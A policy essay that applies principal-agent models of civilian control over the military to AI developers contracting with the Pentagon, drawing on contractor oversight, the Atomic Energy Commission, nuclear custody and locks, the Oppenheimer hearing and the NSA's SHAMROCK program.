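The evidence for this history is reasonable but not conclusive. Sulmasy and Yoo agree that monitoring stayed high in the 1990s, noting that civilians even picked bombing targets in the Kosovo campaign. But Owens writes that there was practically no civilian oversight under Clinton, which contradicts his own summary of Feaver. If observers can't agree on how much monitoring took place, they can fit the model to almost any result afterward. Feaver also developed the theory partly to explain the quarrels of the 1990s, so its fit with that decade is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be.

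Culture also affects behavior, as well as penalties. *Principled Agents* (2017) builds on Feaver's theory by adding the separate cultures of the armed services. AI developers have cultures too, and two companies facing the same penalty may respond differently because their founders and staff care about different things. Feaver's theory can include this, since he counts honor among the military's preferences. But an official estimating a company's "gain from shirking" then needs to know a good deal about its people as well as its finances.

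### When civilians actually punish

The model's results depend heavily on the chance of punishment, so it helps to know what raises it. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compared two cases in which they saw little doubt that a general had been insubordinate: MacArthur's defiance of Truman, and Powell's part in defeating Clinton's 1992–93 plan to let gay people serve openly. Truman punished MacArthur, but Clinton did not punish Powell.

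Bessner and Lorber connect the difference to two factors: how much the issue mattered to the civilian leader, and whether the leader had the military's support for punishing the offender. The Joint Chiefs agreed to MacArthur's removal. In Clinton's case they opposed the policy, and Powell was their chairman. Two cases with opposite results cannot show which factor counted for more, or whether either would be enough alone. Still, the second factor is a useful reminder that punishment depends on more than the president's decision, because punishing one part of an organization usually takes the cooperation of another part.

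Punishing an AI supplier probably also depends on other people's cooperation. The secretary of defense can order the services to drop a model, but officers who depend on it may ask for exemptions, and technical staff have to remove it from their systems. A rival that is able and ready to take over the work makes the threat believable, a little as the Joint Chiefs did in 1951.

Feaver thought that punishing a military depends on its willingness to accept punishment, since soldiers have the weapons. He therefore doubted that his theory would apply in countries prone to coups. *Agency Theory* disagrees because weak governments can get help from their neighbors. In 1998 a group of southern African states intervened in Lesotho after a suspected coup, and the African Union later suspended Mauritania over its 2005 coup. *Agency Theory* admits that the suspension did not reverse the coup.

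A company has no troops, so the government does not need its consent in Feaver's sense, but the law can still obstruct punishment. An officer whom the president removes from command has little prospect of getting the job back through a court, whereas a company can challenge an exclusion, and a judge may suspend or cancel it. The chance of punishment therefore depends partly on whether the government imposed the penalty lawfully.

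### Are contractors easier to control than soldiers?

Scholars applied these ideas to military contractors before frontier AI developers began working with the military. Deane-Peter Baker's *Private Military Companies and Civil-Military Relations Theory* argues that companies that supply armed force, the most extreme type of contractor, fit the model better than armies do. A government can choose among companies, but it generally has only one military and cannot hire another if it is dissatisfied.

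Baker expects companies to shirk differently from soldiers. Soldiers are paid whether or not they fight, so an army may exaggerate the costs of a war it would rather avoid. A private military company earns money when it deploys, so it may play down the costs and oversell the benefits. Baker proposes hiring a separate adviser who earns nothing if the operation goes ahead. The same approach would suit AI procurement, where a developer that charges by use has a reason to recommend more use. An evaluator with no financial interest in the sale could check the developer's claims about reliability.

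Baker also thinks that companies care less than armies do about the autonomy that supervision takes away. A company mainly wants profit, so he expects it to accept more supervision if it is paid enough. It also lacks the moral standing that soldiers gain from their willingness to die for the country, so politicians can overrule it more easily. Competition gives a company a reason to open itself to inspection, because being trusted helps it win contracts.

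These predictions are sensible, but Baker reached them by analyzing concepts and deliberately set aside the cost of monitoring, which is a serious omission because the model depends on that cost. The law professor Martha Minow is much less hopeful. She argues that military outsourcing has escaped both public oversight and ordinary market discipline, and says the Defense Department's failures to enforce its contracts are well documented.

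Commanders can punish soldiers more directly than they can punish a contractor's employees. A commander who catches a soldier neglecting a duty can impose minor penalties without a court-martial, including a reprimand, loss of pay or a short confinement. If a contractor's employee neglects the same duty, the commander usually has to go to a contracting officer, the official with authority over the contract. That officer can record poor performance, demand corrections or end the contract. In serious cases the government can bar the company from federal work. These penalties fall on the company, which then decides what to do about the employee.

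The officials who monitor contractors have a lot to oversee. In fiscal year 2020 the Pentagon committed $420 billion of its $738 billion budget to contracts, according to Bruneau (2023) in *Outsourcing National Defense*. About half of the contract money bought services, which are generally harder to inspect than goods. Most contracting officers he encountered held grades whose top salaries in 2015 ranged from about $67,000 to $95,000, while the federal cap on contractors' salaries was $763,029 in 2012. Bruneau acknowledges that few contractors earn close to the cap, but the gap helps explain why the companies usually have better-informed negotiators.

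The records are also poor. One estimate put the number of contract employees at 464,500 in 2017, and another put it at 561,239 in 2015. Procurement rules did not require agencies to report flexible "other transaction" agreements in the main federal database. By 2020 agencies were supposed to report them, but nothing ensured that they did. Bruneau found so much information missing, classified or commercially confidential that he gave up trying to judge whether contractors were accountable. In the model's terms, the chance of detection may be low simply because nobody has a complete list of what the government bought.

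### Control for whom?

Cohn (2011), in *It Wasn't In My Contract*, compares public and private security agents and leans the opposite way from Baker. She hypothesizes that democratic principles are safer when public agents carry out policy. Her hypothesis does not settle the matter, but it exposes a weakness in Baker's case. A president might find a company easier to control than an army precisely because Congress and the public learn little about what the company does.

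Deborah Avant's 2005 book on private security, which Baker quotes, distinguishes three kinds of control. Functional control means that a force can effectively defend the state's interests. Political control means that it stays within the country's established political structures. Social control means that it respects the values of the wider society. A change can improve one kind of control and damage another.

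If a developer removes a restriction on using its model to analyze data about citizens, the military can do more with the model, so functional control improves. Political control gets worse if Congress has not authorized the surveillance or does not know about it. The effect on social control depends on what the public thinks of the practice, which is hard to find out if it is secret. An executive order that forces the company to remove the restriction would look like a success in a principal-agent model with one principal, but it might be a failure by two of Avant's three standards.

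### What is different about an AI developer

The closest existing comparisons for AI companies are security companies and weapons makers. In *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies Compared to Other Privatisation* (July 2026), Yiokasti Mouratidi found that AI companies share features with each but match neither.

AI developers, like security companies, operate under various voluntary codes, and no treaty binds them directly. But the codes for security companies mostly concern armed people in dangerous places, whereas an AI developer's important choices concern data, software design and what an analyst sees on screen. These choices affect which targets a commander notices, but engineers may make them in peacetime, far from any fighting. An inspector who watches only the war zone would miss those choices.

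A weapons maker also makes its main design decisions in advance, and governments have established ways to deal with that. They control exports, and international law requires them to review new weapons before use. Mouratidi argues that AI still needs work after it is delivered. The models now in military use are generally "frozen", meaning they do not learn during use, so people have to keep checking, retraining and replacing them as a conflict changes. The buyer therefore gets something more like a continuing service, often with company engineers working inside military units. IBM reportedly provided a similar service during the Vietnam War, when it posted 250 employees to Southeast Asia to install and maintain the military's data-processing equipment.

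When a company keeps working on a system after the sale, the Pentagon has more chances to observe the company, but the company also has more chances to shirk. It could quietly assign weaker engineers to the system, which a missile manufacturer can't do to a missile that has left the factory. Mouratidi reports that some governments would like the company to hand over everything at the sale, but admit that they lack the expertise to maintain the systems themselves.

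That shortage of expertise lowers the chance of detection. If a model performs badly, the cause may be careless work, poor military data, an unusual battlefield or a limit in the technology that nobody understands yet. The developer is best placed to identify the cause, but it also has a stake in the answer. But even its own engineers cannot fully predict how a model will behave, and on a classified network the military may know far more than they do about how people are using it. Feaver's theory allows for private knowledge on both sides, though he thought the agent had the advantage.

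The government's main commercial threat is to stop buying from a company, and this threat is weaker against AI developers because they have other customers. The earlier illustration assumed a 50 percent chance that shirking is detected and an 80 percent chance that it is then punished. Losing the Pentagon's business might cost a traditional arms maker 40 units, which makes its expected cost of shirking 16. A developer that sells mostly to businesses and consumers might lose only 20 units, for an expected cost of 8. The government could make up the difference with a penalty that also hurts the company's other sales, but a penalty that harsh is more likely to end up in court and may also punish customers who did nothing wrong.

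Baker's prediction that companies will trade independence for profit has had mixed results among AI developers. OpenAI and Google dropped earlier bans on military uses, as he would expect. But Google gave up its Project Maven contract in 2018, and Anthropic lost its Pentagon business in 2026 after refusing to lift two restrictions. Profit may partly explain these choices too, because a company that depends on scarce engineers, or on customers who value its principles, can lose money by accepting a contract.

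### Several principals at once

A developer answers to its directors, investors, customers and the governments of every country where it operates, as well as to the Pentagon. Any of them can punish it, and they may want opposite things. Suppose the developer would lose 7 units in departing staff and foreign customers if it ran a military program exactly as ordered. Its gain from shirking would rise from 10 to 17, just above the expected penalty of 16, even though the Pentagon had not relaxed its monitoring or punishment.

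Most scholars share Avant's view that an agent gains freedom when the president and Congress disagree. Harnly (2024), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this on three disputes involving the US Air Force. The first concerned the early-1990s repeal of the ban on women flying combat missions. In the second, the Air Force wanted to retire the A-10 attack aircraft and spend the money on newer planes. The Obama administration agreed, but Congress blocked the plan. In the third, the Air Force wanted to keep space operations for itself. Congress resisted a separate Space Force for about two years, then approved it under pressure from the president. The Air Force lost the A-10 and Space Force disputes even though the president and Congress disagreed.

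Harnly concludes that divided principals do not reliably give an agent more autonomy. She also found an instance of the Air Force preferring less autonomy in carrying out a policy, which Feaver's model would not predict. Her three cases, all from a single service, can disprove a universal rule but are not enough to establish a new one.

An AI developer in conflict with the Pentagon may find allies in Congress, but whether they can help depends largely on which branch has authority over the decision. Congress could stop the Air Force from retiring the A-10 because it controls the money, but it has less say over which of several approved suppliers an official chooses. Unlike the Air Force, a developer can also go to court or stop working with the military.

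### Refusing before the contract begins

Feaver's game starts when civilians delegate a task, and it assumes there is an agent to receive it. A company can turn down the job, whereas the US Army as a whole cannot decide to work for someone else, even though individual soldiers can decline to enlist or reenlist.

Economists account for a company's ability to refuse a contract by assuming that it signs only if it expects the contract to be worth more than its best alternative. Suppose a contract is worth 12 units to a developer that does everything properly, and the same engineers and computers could earn 10 elsewhere. The developer signs. If the Pentagon then proposes inspections that would cost the company 3 units, the contract is worth only 9, and an honest company turns it down. Monitoring that would improve the conduct of an agent that cannot leave can therefore result in a government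 having no supplier, or only suppliers that have no better alternative.

A contractor's departure can do serious damage even when no one has disobeyed. After the fall of Kabul in 2021, the Afghan general Sami Sadat wrote that his army had lost its logistics and maintenance support when some 17,000 contractors left that July. They had not shirked, since they left as part of the American withdrawal, but the Afghan army had come to depend on them and could not command or replace them.

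The word "shirking" therefore covers too much when officials apply it to suppliers. Four situations deserve different treatment:

- A company declines a contract, or asks for limits before it signs. It has accepted no task yet, so the two sides are still bargaining.
- A company signs a contract that contains limits and later insists on them. It is working as agreed, even if the buyer has come to regret the terms.
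- A company accepts a task without limits and then openly refuses to do it. This is a breach, but the government knows about it at once and can respond.
- A company accepts the task and secretly does something else, for instance by skipping tests, slowing the work or hiding a fault. This is the behavior that Feaver's model describes best.

When a company conceals something, it will often do so for ordinary commercial reasons. For example, one that is short of staff may put its weaker engineers on a government project because a bigger customer is complaining.

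In *How Blackwater Takes Uncle Sam for a Ride*, Fahn and Hadjer (2014) model the hiring of security companies when behavior is hidden and there is "limited commitment", meaning that the parties cannot fully bind themselves to future promises. Both problems affect how a government should treat an open refusal. Suppose it punishes refusal and concealed shirking equally, with an 80 percent chance of a 40-unit penalty once it detects either. It is certain to notice an open refusal, so the expected penalty is 32 units. It has only a 50 percent chance of detecting concealed shirking, so the expected penalty is 16 units. A company with doubts about a military use would therefore do better to sign the contract and hide its doubts than to refuse openly.

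A government that wants honest suppliers should therefore punish deception much more severely than refusal. If a company that declines a task loses only that contract, its rivals have less reason to conceal their own objections. This is harder when no other company can do the work. A refusal might then harm the country as much as sabotage would, and a company that knows this can get almost any terms by threatening to leave. But punishing refusal more harshly is a poor remedy, because it encourages the kind of concealment that is hardest to detect through monitoring. The government would do better to have a second supplier ready, or to ask Congress to define when a company must sell.

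## How atomic weapons and their laboratories were kept under civilian control

A government has less need to bargain with suppliers if it owns the technology, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. In 1946 Congress gave the bomb's raw material, its factories and the finished weapons to a civilian agency, and gave one of its own committees unusual power to oversee that agency. Some of these arrangements lasted for decades, but others had mostly ended by 1961.

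### From the May-Johnson bill to the Atomic Energy Commission

The army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs. The May-Johnson bill of fall 1945 would have put atomic energy under a part-time board. Serving officers could have sat on the board and held the full-time posts of administrator and deputy administrator, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). Opponents feared that military control would bring an unthinking arms race, bypass democracy and make life unpleasant for scientists. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, thinks it was not entirely fair of them to call it a "military" bill, but the label helped to defeat it.

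Congress passed Senator Brien McMahon's bill as the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, led by five full-time civilians. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Military officers could advise the commission but had no vote on it. An officer had to head the commission's weapons division, and a Military Liaison Committee could appeal the commission's decisions to the service secretaries, who could take the appeal to the president.

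The commission's powers went far beyond those of an ordinary regulator:

- It owned all fissionable material in the country, meaning the plutonium and enriched uranium that make a bomb work. Researchers could borrow some, but never enough for a weapon.
- It owned every plant that could produce a bomb's worth of material in a reasonable time.
- It made the weapons and kept them, though the president had to approve the amount of weapons work at least once a year.
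- It controlled "restricted data", which covered nearly everything about making weapons, whoever had discovered it.

Contractors had little leverage because the government owned the plants they ran. When DuPont gave up running the plutonium plant at Hanford in 1946, General Electric took over, and the plant and the plutonium stayed where they were.

Civilian ownership did not keep the arsenal small. According to the Pentagon's history, it grew from 13 weapons in 1947 to 12,305 in 1959, and a U.S. Congress subcommittee put the number deployed in the early 1970s at tens of thousands. The secrecy also hampered the military. Wainstein, in *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, lists tight civilian control among the reasons few officers in the late 1940s understood atomic matters, which slowed the Air Force's planning.

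Congress could establish civilian control over atomic weapons in 1946 more easily than it could over AI. The army had already paid for the bomb program, so the Atomic Energy Act mostly moved property from one part of the government to another. AI developers trained their models largely with private money, and they sell them to millions of customers. Models are also harder to control than plutonium because they are computer files that can be copied, while making more plutonium takes a reactor. Advanced chips are more like fissionable material because inspectors can count them, but companies own those too.

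Civilian control may not require public ownership, however. In 1964 Congress stopped requiring government ownership of fissionable material but kept the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory powers, according to notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile. Licensing with inspections is probably a more realistic precedent for AI than nationalization, although AI may be harder to inspect, since a nuclear inspector can weigh the material and check it against the books.

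### How the military gained custody

Custody meant counting, guarding, inspecting and repairing the weapons. It did not include the authority to use them. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) explains that Truman reserved that authority for the president, in a system that still exists.

The armed services pressed for custody of atomic weapons in 1948. General Kenneth Nichols argued on their behalf that the weapons had to be ready under a single command, and that the men who would use them in battle needed experience handling and repairing them. Norris Bradbury, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, thought the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. Truman sided with the civilians that July, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, and called custody "the proper function of the civil authorities".

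In practice the civilians already relied on soldiers. At one storage site around 1950, eleven commission employees worked with about 500 military personnel, who inspected and maintained the weapons under commission supervision. Bradbury's technical objection had largely disappeared by then. The remaining argument was political, and it lost ground in small steps:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June–July 1950 | Truman lets the military have 90 bomb assemblies without nuclear parts for training, then approves storing others in Britain and Guam |
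| April 1951 | Truman approves the first transfer of nuclear components; the weapons go to Guam |
| June 1953 | Eisenhower allows enough nuclear components to match the assemblies at some overseas bases and on ships |
| August 1955 | Eisenhower leaves dispersed weapons above 600 kilotons with the commission |
| April 1956 | Eisenhower approves automatic transfer of all finished weapons in a defense emergency, which certain military commanders can declare |
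| February 1959 | Eisenhower gives the military the dispersed high-yield weapons as well |

When Eisenhower took office in 1953, the Atomic Energy Commission held all but a few dozen of about 1,000 bombs, by Wellerstein's count. The Pentagon's requests up to October 1954 would have given the military about half of the stockpile. By 1961 the military held around 90 percent of some 18,000 weapons. A paper that the White House aide Sam Belk forwarded that year, with *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, puts the commission's share at less than 10 percent.

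Even these shares overstate civilian control, because from 1956 the commission let military officers serve as its custodians on ships and aircraft. Some of the weapons that civilians were supposed to keep from the military were therefore guarded by military officers.

Wellerstein finds no single decision that ended civilian custody. Speed began to matter more after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and a practice alert in June 1955 revealed serious delays in handing weapons over to the military. Later commissioners fought less hard to keep custody than David Lilienthal, the first chairman. Designers also moved from bombs with a removable nuclear core to sealed weapons, which made it harder for civilians to withhold the core. Wellerstein warns against overstating the role of this design change, because designers could have kept the core separate if civilian custody had been the priority.

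He suspects that early civilian custody did some good by encouraging leaders to treat the bomb as special when many officers were eager to use it. That is plausible but hard to prove. Presidents kept the legal authority over use after they gave up custody. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* emphasizes this distinction. But Eisenhower authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in some situations, so a civilian would not necessarily have made the decision at the time.

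Custody of this kind would not work for AI. A bomb can deter an enemy while it sits in a bunker, so a separate agency can keep it there until the president releases it. The military uses AI models every day, and a model that nobody could run without a presidential order would be nearly useless. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers may look a little like the commission that held the nuclear cores, but the commissioners were public officials whom the Senate had confirmed.

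### Locks, and the always/never dilemma

Once soldiers held the weapons, civilians needed another way to prevent unauthorized use. Weapons should always work when a legitimate authority orders their use and never otherwise. According to War on the Rocks, Feaver gave this problem its usual name, the "always/never" dilemma, and the trade-off is central to his *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). If an enemy thought a surprise attack could disable the arsenal, it would have a reason to strike first. But one accidental or unauthorized explosion could start a nuclear war.

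Many measures that help with one half of the dilemma hurt the other. In his Senate testimony, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, Feaver (2017) gave the example of letting lower-ranking commanders use nuclear weapons without asking permission. An enemy could not then prevent retaliation by killing the president, but a confused officer might fire. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* treats strict civilian control as a third aim, because steps that strengthen it can make the other two aims harder to balance.

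The problem was worst in Europe, where allied crews operated aircraft and missiles that carried American warheads. Launching one type of missile took two keys, one held by an American officer. In late 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear program for Congress, toured the European bases. They doubted that these arrangements satisfied a law against foreign possession of American weapons and recommended fitting every weapon in NATO Europe with a permissive action link.

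A permissive action link is a coded lock that blocks a weapon's firing mechanism until someone enters the right code. Soldiers can guard, move and maintain the weapon without being able to set it off. Officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon and that a disturbed individual might try to fire one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, but President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all weapons under NATO commands, including those for American forces, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Officials were slower to act on missiles at home. In August 1963 they were still waiting for a feasibility study before deciding on locks for the Minuteman, as the U.S.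 Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows.

The locks restored some of the control that civilians had lost along with custody of the weapons. Their protection still depends on who has the codes and whether those people follow the rules. Feaver told the Senate that reviews had more often found faults in procedures and people than in equipment. He also described a "paradox of control," in which superiors impose rules so tight that subordinates can't do their jobs, and the subordinates find workarounds that their superiors may not know about. The official who got more done with Claude on a home computer than on government systems faced the same temptation to work around the rules.

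A lock on a weapon also offers no protection against an unwise order. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, but CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* questions whether that is enough to secure civilian control, since a president may defer to military expertise.

Locks suit nuclear weapons because they only have to block one dangerous act, which a president will almost never order. An AI model has thousands of uses, and many are hard to tell apart from the request alone. An analyst who asks it to find damaged bridges in satellite images may be planning a relief convoy or an air strike. Developers and the military have other technical controls over models, but a code that only turns the model on would not distinguish between these two uses.

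### A committee with a right to know

The Joint Committee could press for the locks because it had powers that few congressional committees have had. Under the 1946 act, the House and Senate each supplied nine members, with no more than five from the same party. Every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy went to the committee. It could subpoena witnesses and hire its own experts. Most importantly, the commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" without waiting to be asked.

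Congress extended that duty to the Pentagon in 1954, as the military's role grew. In 1958 it gave itself 60 days to block agreements on military nuclear cooperation with allies. The Supreme Court ruled against this type of congressional veto in 1983, so Congress could not simply copy that power for AI contracts.

The committee's right to know worked less well with the Pentagon than with the commission. James Ramey, the committee's staff director, describes the difficulty in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*. The committee understood the law to cover pending decisions, but the Pentagon's procedures provided for reports only on "significant" matters, and only after it had taken final action. The committee received official word of the two-key system only after asking. In January 1960 NATO's American commander decided to put strike forces on alert with complete nuclear weapons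 aboard allied aircraft and missiles. The alert procedures took effect that July, and the committee again complained that nobody had promptly told it of the decision.

Secrecy also limited what members could do with their knowledge. A committee that knows about a classified problem can question officials in private, but it cannot easily involve voters. Ramey complained that officials leaked classified information when it suited them and used secrecy labels to withhold the rest. Newspapers published photographs of the two-key system while it was still officially secret.

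Critics came to see the Joint Committee as the nuclear program's advocate, with some reason. In hearings in 1956 and 1957, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told the committee that no major expansion of production facilities was justified, though the army said it needed 151,000 weapons. The committee kept pressing for more plutonium, and in 1958 Congress authorized $145 million for a new production reactor. Ramey became an atomic energy commissioner in 1962, which suggests how close the committee had grown to the commission it oversaw.

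The committee could also embarrass the program. In 1959 its chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, published a Pentagon report showing that fallout from weapons tests was falling much faster than the commission had predicted. The committee seems to have questioned who held weapons and how safe they were more than how many the country needed. Its members had built their influence and expertise on the program, and few had much to gain from shrinking it.

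Congress dissolved the commission in 1974 and divided its work between regulators and research bodies, according to EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established*. It abolished the Joint Committee in 1977 and gave its responsibilities to several other committees. Oversight of military AI is similarly scattered. A single expert committee might see more of the military's AI work, but the atomic program was easier to define because most of it belonged to one agency. AI is part of so many military systems that Congress would first have to decide what "fully informed" covers.

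### Public laboratories with private managers

Most of the commission's bomb designers worked for contractors. The University of California ran Los Alamos under contract, while the government owned the site, the equipment and the weapons. The 1946 act required contractors who produced fissionable material to report on their work, accept frequent inspections and get permission before subcontracting. This arrangement let the government draw on universities and industry without giving them the technology.

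Government ownership of the laboratories also made contractors replaceable, though the government waited a long time to replace one. In 2006 a consortium that included the University of California took over the management of Los Alamos, and the laboratory stayed in place. The Pentagon has no equivalent option with an AI developer. If it ends a contract, the company keeps the engineers, computers and model, and the Pentagon has to adapt its systems to a different product.

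Although the government owned the laboratory, officials could not easily check its advice. When Bradbury said that soldiers could not maintain the bombs, he knew more than almost anyone, but he was also defending his own institution's role. A second laboratory gave officials another source of advice.

Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, places the debate over a second laboratory in 1951, alongside troubles at Los Alamos. The physicist Edward Teller and his allies thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb, which is far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. The commission opened the new laboratory at Livermore, California, in September 1952. Two months later the United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device, which Los Alamos had designed. Livermore's first two test devices failed in 1953.

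Those early results do not support the claim that Los Alamos had been holding the country back. Livermore's lasting benefit was its people, who had the skills and clearances to challenge another laboratory's design. The two laboratories later reviewed each other's work, and their directors came to report separately each year on the condition of the weapons. The rivalry was less useful for deciding whether to build a weapon at all, because both laboratories depended on money for weapons research.

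AI developers are rivals too, and one company's engineers might easily spot a weakness in another's reliability claims. But they normally cannot inspect a competitor's model in detail, and their employer profits if the competitor loses the contract. The government could require developers to give a neutral reviewer access, but it would still lack an AI equivalent of Livermore, a public laboratory whose staff build the most advanced systems and so know from experience where they go wrong.

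### The Oppenheimer hearing

Expert advice is useful only if the experts feel free to give it. The 1946 act required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone who needed restricted data. The commission then decided whether giving that person access would endanger national security. The test was broad enough to cover much more than spying.

Robert Oppenheimer led Los Alamos during the war and later chaired the commission's scientific advisory committee. In October 1949 the committee advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled it three months later. Lewis Strauss, a strong supporter of the bomb, was chairing the commission when it suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953.

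A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. It found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. Among other things, the majority objected to his conduct toward the hydrogen bomb program, including his lack of enthusiasm for it. The commission then ruled against him four to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. It cited his character and his associations with communists, and said it was not judging his opinions on the bomb.

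The security concerns had some basis. Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to security officers about a wartime approach made on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the commission already knew about most of the evidence when it cleared him in 1947. The dispute over the hydrogen bomb came afterward and very likely influenced the 1954 decision against him. In 2022 the US energy secretary voided that decision because the process had been unfair.

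In Feaver's terms, Oppenheimer had advised his principal and lost the argument, and officials later treated his advice as a kind of shirking. Revoking his clearance was an easy way to punish him because it required neither a criminal charge nor proof that he had disobeyed an order. The case gave other scientists good reason to keep quiet, though no one can count how many did.

AI researchers have some protection that Oppenheimer lacked. Because the government had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, a designer without a clearance could not do the same work elsewhere, whereas an AI engineer without one can build commercial models and criticize the Pentagon in public. This protection is weakest for engineers who work on classified networks, whose warnings matter most. An engineer who has seen a model fail on such a network needs a clearance to keep observing the model there, and may be unable to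 describe the failure to anyone without one. Officials who review clearances should therefore have no say in whether an engineer's technical advice was sound, and an engineer who loses a clearance after giving unwelcome advice should be able to appeal to someone outside the program.

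## How signals intelligence and the companies that helped it came under oversight

The government owned the plants that made atomic weapons, but it has never owned most of the networks that carry the world's messages. The National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications, has therefore always needed help from private companies. President Truman created the agency in 1952 with a top secret directive, and Congress passed no law to limit it for its first quarter century. In the 1970s, the agency's general counsel told a Senate investigation that no statute controlled its interception of signals.

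### Thirty years of telegrams

During the Second World War, censorship laws gave the military access to all international telegrams. The program that became known as SHAMROCK began as a way to keep such access. In August 1945 the army sent two representatives to New York to ask three telegraph companies to keep supplying foreign governments' messages voluntarily. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) reconstructs those visits from army memos.

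An official at ITT refused outright. A vice president of Western Union agreed on the condition that the attorney general did not rule the practice illegal. The army's representatives then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to hold out. ITT's president gave in the same day, on the same condition. RCA's president wanted to hear from the attorney general before agreeing.

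The companies had good reason to hesitate. The Communications Act of 1934 barred their employees from disclosing messages, and their own lawyers uniformly advised them to stay out. All three were nevertheless taking part by early October 1945, and they went on seeking assurances for four years:

| Date | What the companies received |
|---|---|
| August–October 1945 | The program starts; no surviving record shows that the attorney general gave the assurance they wanted |
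| December 1947 | Defense Secretary James Forrestal, saying he speaks for Truman, promises ITT and RCA that they will not face prosecution, but warns that he cannot bind his successors |
| June 1948 | The Pentagon asks Congress to legalize the practice, then gives up because it does not want a debate on the Senate floor |
| 1949 | Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, says the president and attorney general approve |
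| After 1949 | No known assurance |

RCA and ITT handed over nearly all their international traffic, while Western Union supplied only certain foreign messages. At first people sorted paper tapes and microfilm by hand, and the volume made it hard to select telegrams by their content. The companies then began storing messages on magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA could search RCA's traffic by computer and pick out the telegrams of particular Americans. The only change the companies saw was the new storage format. The NSA never told them that it was reading Americans' messages, and none of their officials could recall asking.

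Very few people were in a position to question the program. Within the NSA, only the director, the deputy director and one lower-level manager were responsible for it, and only two people held the manager's job in 23 years. Louis Tordella, the deputy director from 1958 to 1974, knew of no president after Truman who had heard of the program. In 1946 only two or three people at each company knew about it, and later executives assumed that somebody had approved it properly. According to NSA documents, a Western Union International executive discovered the government's microfilm machine in the company's transmission room in 1968. The courier who collected the film said he was from the Defense Department and did not know the basis for the arrangement. The company kept giving the government copies of messages sent to one foreign country until 1972.

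Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK in May 1975. The NSA's stated reasons were that the program no longer produced much valuable intelligence and that the risk of exposure had increased.

### What the Church Committee found

The Senate committee that uncovered the program, chaired by Frank Church, originally planned to investigate only the CIA, according to the Department of Defense's *Time of Investigations Part 1*. Snider, one of the two staff members the committee assigned to the NSA, recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that retired employees complained to him about parking spaces. He also recalls that the congressional committees that funded the agency had one cleared staff member each, and that neither knew of any problem.

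The first real clue came in May 1975 from a CIA list of its own possible misdeeds, which mentioned an office in New York for copying telegrams. The NSA did not answer Snider's questions for weeks, then offered to brief only two senators. In August, the New York Times reported that the NSA was eavesdropping on Americans' international messages. The agency briefed Snider within the month because it wanted to explain its side.

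The Church Committee could not establish how many telegrams the NSA had read in total, but it did report these numbers:

- In SHAMROCK's last two or three years, analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.
- From 1969 to 1973 the NSA issued about 2,000 reports on messages it had selected with "watch lists" of Americans' names, many of them antiwar and civil rights activists. The lists were meant to reveal foreign control of the protests, and the committee found no significant evidence of any.
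- A separate list of 450 Americans suspected of drug dealing led to about 1,900 reports.
- The NSA kept files that covered about 75,000 Americans until it destroyed them in 1974. For at least 13 years CIA employees searched these files without NSA supervision.

The NSA had no warrants for the telegrams or the watch lists. President Ford telephoned senators and sent his attorney general to argue against publication, but the committee voted to publish its findings and name the companies. Months later, in March 1976, the Pentagon told the committee that an NSA employee had found a file on SHAMROCK. It contained the memos about the 1945 visits.

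### Committees, a court and inspectors general

The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. These committees hold closed hearings, authorize the intelligence agencies' spending and can investigate whole programs. A 1980 law required the agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed", the same duty that the Atomic Energy Commission had owed to the congressional committee that oversaw it.

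The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) gave judges a role in approving surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the ordinary procedure. The attorney general approves an application, which then goes to a special court that Congress created for the purpose. A judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the phone line or account in question. The judge hears only the government's side. If the court refuses, the government can appeal to a court of review.

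Inspectors general work inside the agencies, where they audit programs, investigate complaints, and report to the agency's head and to Congress. For decades the NSA's director chose its inspector general. Under a 2014 law, the president appoints the inspector general with Senate confirmation, so the inspector general no longer owes the job to the director.

### The program that avoided the court

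After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some communications between the United States and foreign countries without court orders, and to collect phone and internet records in bulk. Telephone companies helped. The New York Times revealed part of the program in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the administration's request.

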